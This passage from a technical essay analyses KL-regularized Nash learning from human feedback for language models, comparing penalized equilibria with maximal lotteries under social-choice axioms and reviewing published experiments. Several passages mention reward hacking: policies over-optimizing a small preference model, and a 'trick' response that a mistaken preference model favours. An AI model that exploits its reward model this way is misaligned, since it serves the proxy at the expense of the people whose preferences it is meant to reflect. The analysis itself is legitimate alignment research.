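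So at the penalty strengths in use, Condorcet consistency fails almost completely for exact strings of this length. This failure is less serious because users usually care about the answer, not its exact wording. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. If 1 per cent of the starting model's responses give some answer, that answer has a log-probability of −4.6, however long the responses are. If annotators don't care how it is worded, all the wordings are exact clones, and the group behaves like a single response with a reference probability of 0.01. At τ = 0.01, a 60–40 majority adds 10 nats to the answer's log-odds, more than enough to overcome that low starting probability.

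But annotators do care about wording, and in long texts this can matter as much as the majority's view of the answers. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. Every wording of b is equally good. The wordings of a vary in quality, following a normal distribution under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the margin scale, so a typical pair of them splits annotators about 56–44. Every wording of a still beats b by the same 0.1, which makes a's wordings a component. Write s for their total probability. The formula for components derived earlier gives

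log(s/(1 − s)) = 0.1/τ − (0.05s/τ)²/2.

At the solution, the probability s of the majority's answer is 0.72 at τ = 0.1, 0.92 at τ = 0.02 and 0.76 at τ = 0.008. If annotators didn't care about wording, s would be above 0.999 at τ = 0.008. Weakening the penalty from 0.02 to 0.008 lowers s here because the majority's preference adds an amount proportional to 1/τ, while moving to better wordings subtracts an amount that grows more like 1/τ².

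This example is artificial in that a better wording of a would normally do better against b too. If each wording's advantage carried over in full, the second term would be added instead of subtracted and would lose its factor of s. At τ = 0.008, a's log-odds would then be 12.5 + 19.5 = 32. Real text probably lies between these two cases. In both, the room to improve a's wording changes the log-odds by about as much as the 60–40 majority does, so a small τ doesn't by itself guarantee that the policy follows the majority's view of the answers.

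### What happens when researchers vary the penalty?

The comparison tables of Munos and colleagues hold τ at 0.008, so they don't show how results depend on it. They do vary a related setting. During training, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting model, proportional to π^(1−β) μ^β. Call this blend π′. With β fixed, training can come to rest only where

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((Mπ′)(y)/τ).

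Raise both sides to the power 1 − β and multiply by μ(y)^β. The left side becomes the blend, so

π′(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((1 − β)(Mπ′)(y)/τ).

This is the equilibrium equation with a weight of τ/(1 − β). The opponent is therefore the equilibrium of a more heavily penalized game, and the trained policy is the best reply to it at the original weight. Only β = 0, which is ordinary self-play, aims at the regularized equilibrium for τ itself. (The derivation blends whole responses, whereas the experiments blend one token at a time, so it describes them only approximately.)

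The next table gives the win rate for each pairing. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than the models being trained, judged 2,000 samples per pairing, so each win rate is accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points.

| β | Opponent's effective τ | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 0.009 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
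| 0.375 | 0.013 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 0.021 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.032 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | infinite (the opponent is μ) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Performance drops sharply when the opponent stays close to the starting model. At β = 1, the best reply ranks responses by their Borda score against μ, and the resulting policy loses to every other trained model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfits the preference model by exploiting one fixed opponent. Saturation may also contribute, because once a policy beats the starting model 94 per cent of the time, further games against it can provide little training signal. Borda's rule alone is unlikely to be the cause, since RLHF also ranks responses by a kind of Borda score and does well.

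The small differences at the top of the table are harder to attribute to the opponent's penalty. The policy trained with β = 0.125 beats the self-play policy 59 per cent of the time. If self-play had reached the equilibrium, the formula for policies would require the winner to be at least 11 nats further from the starting model. Incomplete training, or a disagreement between PaLM 2 and the preference model used in training, seems at least as likely an explanation. If a trained model failed a test of an axiom, the failure could similarly come from the penalty, the preference model or the training.

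The win rate against the starting model μ also gives a rough idea of how far training moved the policy π. At the equilibrium, the win rate minus one half equals τ times the sum of the two KL divergences between π and μ. The self-play policy wins 98.3 per cent of the time, a margin of 0.483, and dividing by τ = 0.008 gives a sum of about 60 nats. The largest possible sum at this τ is 62.5 nats. If the self-play policy is near the equilibrium, annotators' preferences moved it almost as far from μ as the penalty allows.

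Zhang and colleagues compared a penalty of τ = 0.0025 with no penalty (τ = 0). They trained a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B for three rounds, using an automated judge in place of annotators. With a pairwise preference model as the judge, the penalty raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 37.5 to 41.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, the score rose from 37.3 to 38.3 per cent. With a reward model as the judge, the penalty added 3.2 points on AlpacaEval and none on Arena-Hard. Responses were about 3 per cent shorter with the penalty in all four comparisons.

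The run with τ = 0 also stopped after three rounds, so it does not test the maximal lottery. Each exact round can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/η, or 133 nats, so three rounds without the penalty can change them by at most 400 nats. The fully converged equilibrium at τ = 0.0025 has the same limit. With the penalty, each round also undoes a third of the earlier movement, which lowers the three-round limit to 281 nats. The experiment therefore compared two policies that were both still limited in how far they could move from the starting model.

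Zhang and colleagues' choice of training pairs also changes the game. For each prompt they generated eight responses, paired the best with the worst, and, with the preference model, kept only the pairs in which the best one won. The loss then treats every pair as a clear win, whatever share of people would agree. This resembles the flattened payoff from the Condorcet section, so τ = 0.0025 may understate how strongly training follows the judge.

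Tang and colleagues studied the penalty most closely. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with several penalties, tuned the weight of each, and compared the results with SPPO, which has no penalty. Besides the usual KL divergence of π from μ, they tried the forward KL, which is the divergence of μ from π, and the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. They also measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlap in wording, using self-BLEU, a score that is lower when the responses are more varied.

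| Penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| usual KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| usual KL and forward KL together | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The usual KL penalty also raised a LLaMA model's score from 38.8 to 43.7 per cent, but a small Gemma model's only from 50.5 to 51.8. Forward KL alone slightly lowered LLaMA's score. The exact weight may matter less than having a penalty at all, though the evidence is thin. On a separate automated quality measure for Mistral, SPPO scored 0.716, and the usual KL penalty scored 0.718 at λ = 0.5 and 0.715 at λ = 1.

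In a rerun of SPPO without a penalty, the AlpacaEval score peaked at 29.2 per cent in the third round and fell to 24.5 per cent by the ninth, while the average response grew by two thirds. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization. The preference model has only 0.4 billion parameters, and a policy that moves far from the starting model may produce responses that the preference model misjudges. This fits the first reason Munos and colleagues gave for the penalty. It also limits how much a smaller τ can help, because a smaller τ brings the policy closer to the maximal lottery for the preference model's estimates but may take it further from the maximal lottery for people's actual preferences.

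The gain in variety agrees with the theory, since a penalized equilibrium always keeps some of the starting model's spread. But self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a policy could score well by phrasing one majority opinion in 16 ways. Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether the policy represents disagreement among annotators.

### Do trained models inherit the maximal lottery's properties?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries and therefore inherit their good properties. They support this with a theorem about the game without a KL penalty and with controlled experiments on language models. According to their summary, the experiments show that their approach is better than standard RLHF at following the majority, handling majority cycles, and resisting irrelevant alternatives.

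The penalized equilibrium would do well on the simple examples that motivate the paper. In the five-annotator example, with τ = 0.008 and a uniform reference, the Condorcet winner, blue, gets more than 99.99 per cent of the probability whether or not green is an option. In the colour cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, the equilibrium at the same τ is close to the maximal lottery's even split, with red at 0.34, blue at 0.30 and green at 0.36, even if the starting model answers red 80 per cent of the time and blue and green 10 per cent each.

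The claim is therefore a good approximation for short lists of short answers with wide margins. These are also the easiest conditions for the penalized game, so success under them is little evidence of success with narrow majorities, answers the starting model rarely gives, or long texts with many wordings. Beating RLHF is also a weaker result than satisfying an axiom. The three properties tested don't include clone, composition or population consistency, the last two of which together characterize the maximal lottery.

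Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that a model trained with RLHF will put nearly all its probability on the top response only if the KL term is made negligible, "either by training for long enough or by giving it a small ...". A small weight does help, but longer training doesn't, in either RLHF or Nash learning, if the penalty's weight and reference stay fixed.

Their experiments come closer than the others described here to testing axioms on trained language models. Munos, Zhang, Tang and their colleagues compare win rates, length, variety and benchmark scores, and none of these comparisons checks an axiom. A direct test would train the same model on the same preferences at several values of τ, then sort a large sample of its responses by the answer they give. It would need cases in which the penalized equilibrium and the maximal lottery give different results. Suppose there are only two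 possible answers, wording doesn't matter, and 51 per cent of annotators prefer the answer that the starting model gives 1 per cent of the time. The maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer, while the penalized equilibrium gives it 3.4 per cent of the time at τ = 0.008 and 36 per cent at τ = 0.0025. With a 60–40 majority, both figures would be above 99.9 per cent, and the test couldn't distinguish the two rules.

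## Would another penalty or a moving reference keep more axioms?

Each alternative restores some axioms but loses another useful property. If the developer keeps replacing the reference policy with the latest trained policy, training leads back to a maximal lottery but gradually loses the stability that the penalty provided. A penalty on squared probabilities can give a Condorcet winner probability 1, but exact clones then change the result. Penalties based on the ratio of π to μ, such as KL, handle exact clones correctly but violate other axioms.

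### Is the penalty a bias?

Wang and colleagues argue that the equilibrium of the penalized game can fail to reflect what people prefer. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, object that the penalized equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every other policy, which is the property they want. They see the KL terms as an aid to stable training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this bias unavoidable in algorithms that rely on regularization.

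Other researchers see benefits in the penalty itself. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn that maximizing an observed preference without a penalty often leads to reward hacking, less varied output and hallucinated text. Korkmaz, discussed earlier, claims that regularization improves the rule's axiomatic properties.

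There is also a statistical argument for a penalty. Suppose errors in the preference model change each response's average margin against the trained policy by at most e. Without a penalty, a rival policy can beat the trained one by up to e because of those errors. With the KL penalty, a rival at distance d from the trained policy gains at most ed from the errors and loses at least τd²/2 to the penalty, so its net gain is at most e²/(2τ). If e is 0.01 and τ is 0.1, this limit is 0.0005. Lee and colleagues prove a squared bound of this kind for every strongly convex penalty. But the bound counts the penalty as part of the payoff, so people who think the penalty shouldn't be there won't find the argument persuasive.

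The two sides partly disagree about which preferences matter. The first considers the true preference matrix, and the second considers the matrix that a neural network estimates. The penalty discounts real preferences and estimation errors by the same rule. At τ = 0.008, a real 51–49 majority adds only 1.25 to the log-odds of its answer. A trick that the preference model wrongly favours by 0.2 gains 25, enough to overcome reference odds of 70 billion to 1 against it. At that strength, the penalty blocks narrow majorities more reliably than large errors, unless the error favours a particular long string that the starting model would almost never write.

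### How does a moving reference lead back to a maximal lottery?

Let π₁ be the regularized equilibrium with reference μ, π₂ the equilibrium with reference π₁, and so on. Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL both use this scheme. The identity from the second section applies to every round, with the previous policy as the reference:

log(πₙ(y)/πₙ₋₁(y)) = (Mπₙ)(y)/τ + KL(πₙ‖πₙ₋₁).

Add this up over N rounds. On the left, everything cancels except the last policy and the first reference. Writing π̄ for the average of the N policies,

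log(π_N(y)/μ(y)) = (N/τ)(Mπ̄)(y) + Σ KL(πₙ‖πₙ₋₁), summing over the N rounds.

The left side is at most log(1/μ(y)) and the divergences are never negative, so

(Mπ̄)(y) ≤ (τ/N) log(1/μ(y)).

The average policy therefore has the same guarantee as the equilibrium of a single game with penalty τ/N. If the policies converge, their average converges to the same limit. No rival can beat that limit, so it is a maximal lottery even though τ stays fixed.

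The formula for policies explains why the policies should settle. If q is any maximal lottery, then

KL(q‖πₙ) ≤ KL(q‖πₙ₋₁) − KL(πₙ‖πₙ₋₁).

Each round reduces the divergence between q and the policy by at least the size of the policy's move. The initial divergence is finite, so the moves must shrink towards zero. Wang et al. and Liu, Oikonomou et al. (COMAL) both state theorems that the policies themselves converge. COMAL's theorem assumes a maximal lottery that puts positive probability on every response the starting model can give, which excludes every prompt with a Condorcet winner.

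A direct argument covers that case. A Condorcet winner w beats every policy in the sequence, so its probability rises each round. If its smallest margin is m, it beats πₙ by at least m(1 − πₙ(w)), and the bound on the average policy gives

1 − π_N(w) ≤ τ log(1/μ(w))/(mN).

This is the bound from the Condorcet section divided by the number of rounds. With only two responses, the relation is exact, and N rounds at τ give the same policy as one round at τ/N. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer a, μ(a) is 0.01, and τ is 0.1, then a becomes more probable than the other response in round 46.

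A developer could instead solve a single game with a tiny τ, but that game would take longer to solve. COMAL solves each penalized game in small steps that each cut the divergence from the equilibrium by a guaranteed fraction. At the largest step size the theorem allows, halving the divergence takes at most about 70 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 110,000 at τ = 0.0025. The steps per round grow like 1/τ² when τ is small, while the number of rounds needed for a given bound falls only in proportion to τ. By these guarantees, many rounds with a moderate penalty take fewer steps in total than a few rounds with a weak one.

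In practice it is hard to tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference after a fixed number of training steps. They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on prompts about safety. On one set of prompts, a separate model that scores harmfulness (lower is safer) gave the fine-tuned model 6.37 and the three successive policies −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38. GPT-4o preferred the last policy to the fine-tuned model in 79.5 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 9.6 per cent. A version with a fixed reference did clearly worse. The gains in general abilities were small, with four rounds raising a Llama-3-8B model's average on a public leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95.

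Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues first tested their method on a game with three responses, where it was the only algorithm whose latest policy reached the equilibrium. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations and report win rates above 50 per cent against every method they compared it with. This result is much weaker than winning half the time against every possible policy.

Neither set of experiments separates the effect of moving the reference from the effect of a weaker penalty. After three rounds, the annotators' preferences have had up to three times as much influence on the log-odds, so a fairer comparison would use a fixed reference with a third of the penalty. Longer training may not help. When Tang and colleagues trained without any penalty, quality peaked in the third round and then fell.

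### What if training stops early?

The majority cycle from the second section illustrates the intermediate rounds. Each response beats the next by 0.5, μ is (0.443, 0.397, 0.160) and τ is 0.5. With a fixed reference, the policy stays at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Solving each round numerically with a moving reference gives the following results.

| Round | a | b | c | Exploitability | KL of the maximal lottery from the policy |
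|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (μ) | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.241 | 0.262 | 0.128 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.448 | 0.218 | 0.334 | 0.115 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.269 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

The last column falls by about a quarter each round, and by round 25 all three probabilities are within one percentage point of 1/3. But the policy spirals inwards, so it can become easier to beat before it becomes harder to beat. The round 2 policy loses to its best opponent by a wider margin than the starting model loses to its own.

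The spiral also breaks a fixed reference's guarantee that the regularized equilibrium never loses to the model that training started from. With a moving reference, each policy beats the one just before it, but in a cycle it can still lose to the starting model. In round 8, the starting model beats the trained policy by about 0.012.

If the maximal lottery is unique, all its axioms hold again in the limit, including Condorcet consistency, composition consistency, population consistency, Pareto efficiency and neutrality. If there are ties, the maximal lottery that training reaches still depends on the starting model. For example, two responses that split the annotators evenly keep their initial reference probabilities however many rounds the developer runs.

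This can even break population consistency, which the fixed-reference equilibrium always satisfies. Suppose the starting model answers red 80 per cent of the time, and a second trio has the reverse of Ana, Bob and Carla's cyclic colour rankings. The policy converges to 1/3 for each colour when trained on either trio alone, but when trained on both together it keeps answering red 80 per cent of the time, because every comparison is a tie. Stopping early doesn't restore the axiom. With three or more responses, two groups can reach the same policy in round 2 through different policies in round 1, and the merged group then generally reaches a different policy.

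Composition consistency, by contrast, can improve long before the limit. In a single game, a component's odds are multiplied by exp(−KL(ρ‖μ_C)) when annotators' preferences change the split inside it. With a moving reference, each round's factor depends only on that round's change. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small changes reduce the odds less in total than one large change. In the earlier example, a beats both versions of b by 60–40 and every annotator prefers b1 to b2. After one round at τ = 0.1, a has probability 0.760, compared with 0.731 if annotators were indifferent between b1 and b2. After ten rounds at τ = 1, a has about 0.738, and b1 has 86 per cent of the component's probability instead of 77.

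With a moving reference, a heavy penalty in each round even helps with ties. In the example where a ties with both b and b′ but two thirds of voters prefer b to b′, composition consistency requires a to keep probability 1/2. With a fixed reference, a's probability goes to 2/3 as τ goes to zero. With a moving reference, it ends at about 0.55 for τ = 0.1 and about 0.505 for τ = 1.

Moving the reference gradually weakens the limit on each annotator's influence. With n annotators and two responses, one person who switches sides changes the log-odds by 1/(nτ) under a fixed reference and by N/(nτ) after N rounds of updating it. The effect of the preference model's errors grows at the same rate, while the starting model's contribution to the log-odds stays constant. Choosing when to stop is therefore much like choosing τ.

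### Training against the current policy

A simpler update compares responses with the current policy, so that no round requires solving a game:

πₙ₊₁(y) ∝ πₙ(y) exp((Mπₙ)(y)/τ).

The only change is that Mπₙ replaces Mπₙ₊₁ in the exponent, but in a majority cycle this makes the policy spiral outwards. If the maximal lottery q uses every response, q ties with πₙ, and KL(q‖π) grows each round by the logarithm of the normalizing constant. That constant is the average of exp((Mπₙ)(y)/τ) over πₙ. It is at least 1 because the exponents average to zero and the exponential is convex.

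*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* studies this update for many agents who observe each other. If all of them always give the same response, they keep giving it whatever anyone prefers, because the update can't bring back a response with zero probability. If the agents' combined preferences have a Condorcet winner, policies that start close enough to always giving it converge to it. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every single-response policy is unstable.

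The paper's guarantee applies to the average policy over all rounds, which is an approximate maximal lottery. For one agent choosing among the four budget proposals from a uniform start, 1,000 rounds at the best fixed τ (about 9.5) give an average policy that loses to no rival by more than 0.026. No single checkpoint has this guarantee, so a developer who wanted it would have to store all 1,000 models and pick one at random for each answer.

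With several agents, the average approximates the maximal lottery of a weighted electorate, and the error is larger if the agents disagree. An agent's weight is its share of the network's attention divided by its τ. An agent that halves its τ doubles the weight of its annotators, so the rule no longer treats all annotators equally.

Chen and colleagues prevent the outward spiral with an algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights. Each round, it takes a trial step using the margins from the previous round, then measures the margins against the trial policy and uses those for the real step. This approximates the moving-reference update, which uses margins against the next policy, without solving a game. After an initial period, the latest policy approaches a maximal lottery exponentially fast. The number of steps needed to bring exploitability below δ grows like log(1/δ), compared with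 1/δ² for Magnetic Preference Optimization in their comparison of published guarantees.

But the theorem assumes that some maximal lottery gives every response a positive probability, which fails even in the budget example, where D gets zero probability. A language model can produce endless gibberish that loses to any sensible answer, so the assumption can only hold on a short list of serious candidates. The guaranteed speed also depends on the cube of the smallest probability in the limiting lottery, which is one in a million if that probability is 0.01. The starting policy still breaks ties, since Chen and colleagues prove that the limit, if there is one, is the maximal lottery closest to the starting policy.

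### A penalty on squared probabilities

Another option is to replace τ KL(π‖μ) with (ρ/2)‖π‖², where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalty has no reference policy and is smallest when all responses are equally likely. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* uses such a penalty, plus a charge for expensive models, to choose among AI systems for each prompt. The paper treats every system with positive probability as a winner, and a KL penalty would give every system positive probability.

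At the equilibrium there is a constant c such that, for every response,

(Mπ)(y) − ρπ(y) ≤ c,

with equality if the policy uses y. Try the policy that always gives a Condorcet winner w. For w the left side is −ρ, so c = −ρ. For any other response y it is −M(w, y). The condition therefore holds exactly when M(w, y) ≥ ρ for every y, and a Condorcet winner gets probability 1 if and only if all its margins are at least ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a 60–40 majority is just enough. If there are only two responses and the margin m is smaller than ρ, the winner gets (1 + m/ρ)/2, which is 0.55 for a 51–49 majority.

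Pareto efficiency also survives exactly if ρ is at most 1/2 and annotators have consistent rankings. Suppose everyone prefers y to z and the policy uses z. The equilibrium condition gives

ρ(π(y) − π(z)) ≥ (Mπ)(y) − (Mπ)(z) ≥ (π(y) + π(z))/2.

With ρ ≤ 1/2, this would require π(y) − π(z) to be at least π(y) + π(z), which is impossible when π(z) is positive. Neutrality also holds, because the penalty treats all responses alike.

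Exact clones, however, change the result. If a group with total probability s consists of k equally likely clones, its penalty is (ρ/2)s²/k, so the same total costs less with more clones. Suppose a beats b by m < ρ and b appears k times. Setting the two sides' conditions equal gives the group a probability of

s = (1 − m/ρ)/(1 + 1/k).

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, a gets 0.75 against a single b and 0.667 against two copies of b, and its share approaches 0.5 as the number of copies grows. If m is at least ρ, adding copies has no effect.

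Adding a reference doesn't solve this. With the penalty (ρ/2)‖π − μ‖², splitting b's reference probability among clones lowers the clones' combined probability, because taking a given amount of probability from several entries adds less to the penalty than taking it all from one. If μ gives a and b half each, m = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, then a gets probability 0.625 against one b and 0.667 against two.

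The plain squared penalty has another weakness for language models. If the preference model wrongly prefers some strange string to everything else by a margin of ρ, that string gets probability 1, however unlikely it was under the starting model. The penalty does handle the earlier example of 27²⁰ strings, where a sensible answer that everyone prefers gets probability 1 for any ρ up to 1/2.

### Penalties based on ratios

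An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π‖μ) = Σ μ(y) f(π(y)/μ(y)), summing over all responses y,

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL is the case f(t) = t log t. Forward KL uses f(t) = −log t, and half the chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. The results below assume that f is strictly convex.

Split b into exact clones that share its reference probability, and fix the group's total probability s. The split inside the group doesn't affect any comparison, so each player chooses the cheapest one. By Jensen's inequality,

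Σ μ(y) f(π(y)/μ(y)) ≥ μ(b) f(s/μ(b)), summing over the clones,

with equality when every clone has the same ratio π(y)/μ(y). The cheapest split therefore follows the reference proportions and costs exactly what b cost before. The players face the old game again, and no other response's probability changes. Chi-squared shows why the squared penalty fails this test. It divides each squared difference by μ(y), and that division exactly offsets the saving from splitting.

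The behaviour of f near zero determines what happens to a Condorcet winner. The policy that always gives w is the equilibrium exactly when

M(w, y) ≥ τ [f′(1/μ(w)) − f′(0)] for every other response y.

For both kinds of KL, the slope f′(0) is minus infinity, so no response gets probability 1. For half of chi-squared, the condition for w to get probability 1 is M(w, y) ≥ τ/μ(w), which is easier for a common response to meet than a rare one. The next table compares the penalties on two responses, with weights that make the penalties equally strong near an even split.

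| Probability of the majority's choice a (τ = 0.01, ρ = 0.02) | 51–49, μ(a) = 0.5 | 60–40, μ(a) = 0.5 | 51–49, μ(a) = 0.01 | 60–40, μ(a) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.731 | above 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.996 |
| half of chi-squared | 0.750 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| forward KL | 0.707 | 0.952 | 0.100 | 0.901 |
| squared probabilities, no reference | 0.750 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |

Chi-squared satisfies the axiom exactly when the starting model already gives the winner often, and does much worse than KL when it doesn't. It limits how much training can promote rare responses, which is consistent with a proof cited by Lee and colleagues that it limits over-optimization. But it also holds back rare responses that a clear majority prefers.

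Population consistency holds for all of these penalties. The earlier proof still works, since averaging the two groups' equilibrium conditions also preserves the inequality for unused responses. The axiom also applies more often when a penalty allows probability 1. With the squared penalty and ρ = 0.1, the policies for a group split 60–40 for a and a group split 80–20 for a both choose a every time, and so does the policy for their union. With KL, the two groups' policies differ, so the axiom doesn't apply.

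This success limits what any such penalty can achieve. The 2026 revision of the theorem that Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 implies that a rule satisfying population consistency and the background conditions must fail composition consistency unless it always chooses maximal lotteries. Changing the penalty can remove the problem with exact clones, as f-divergences do, but comparisons inside a component will still affect the result in some cases.
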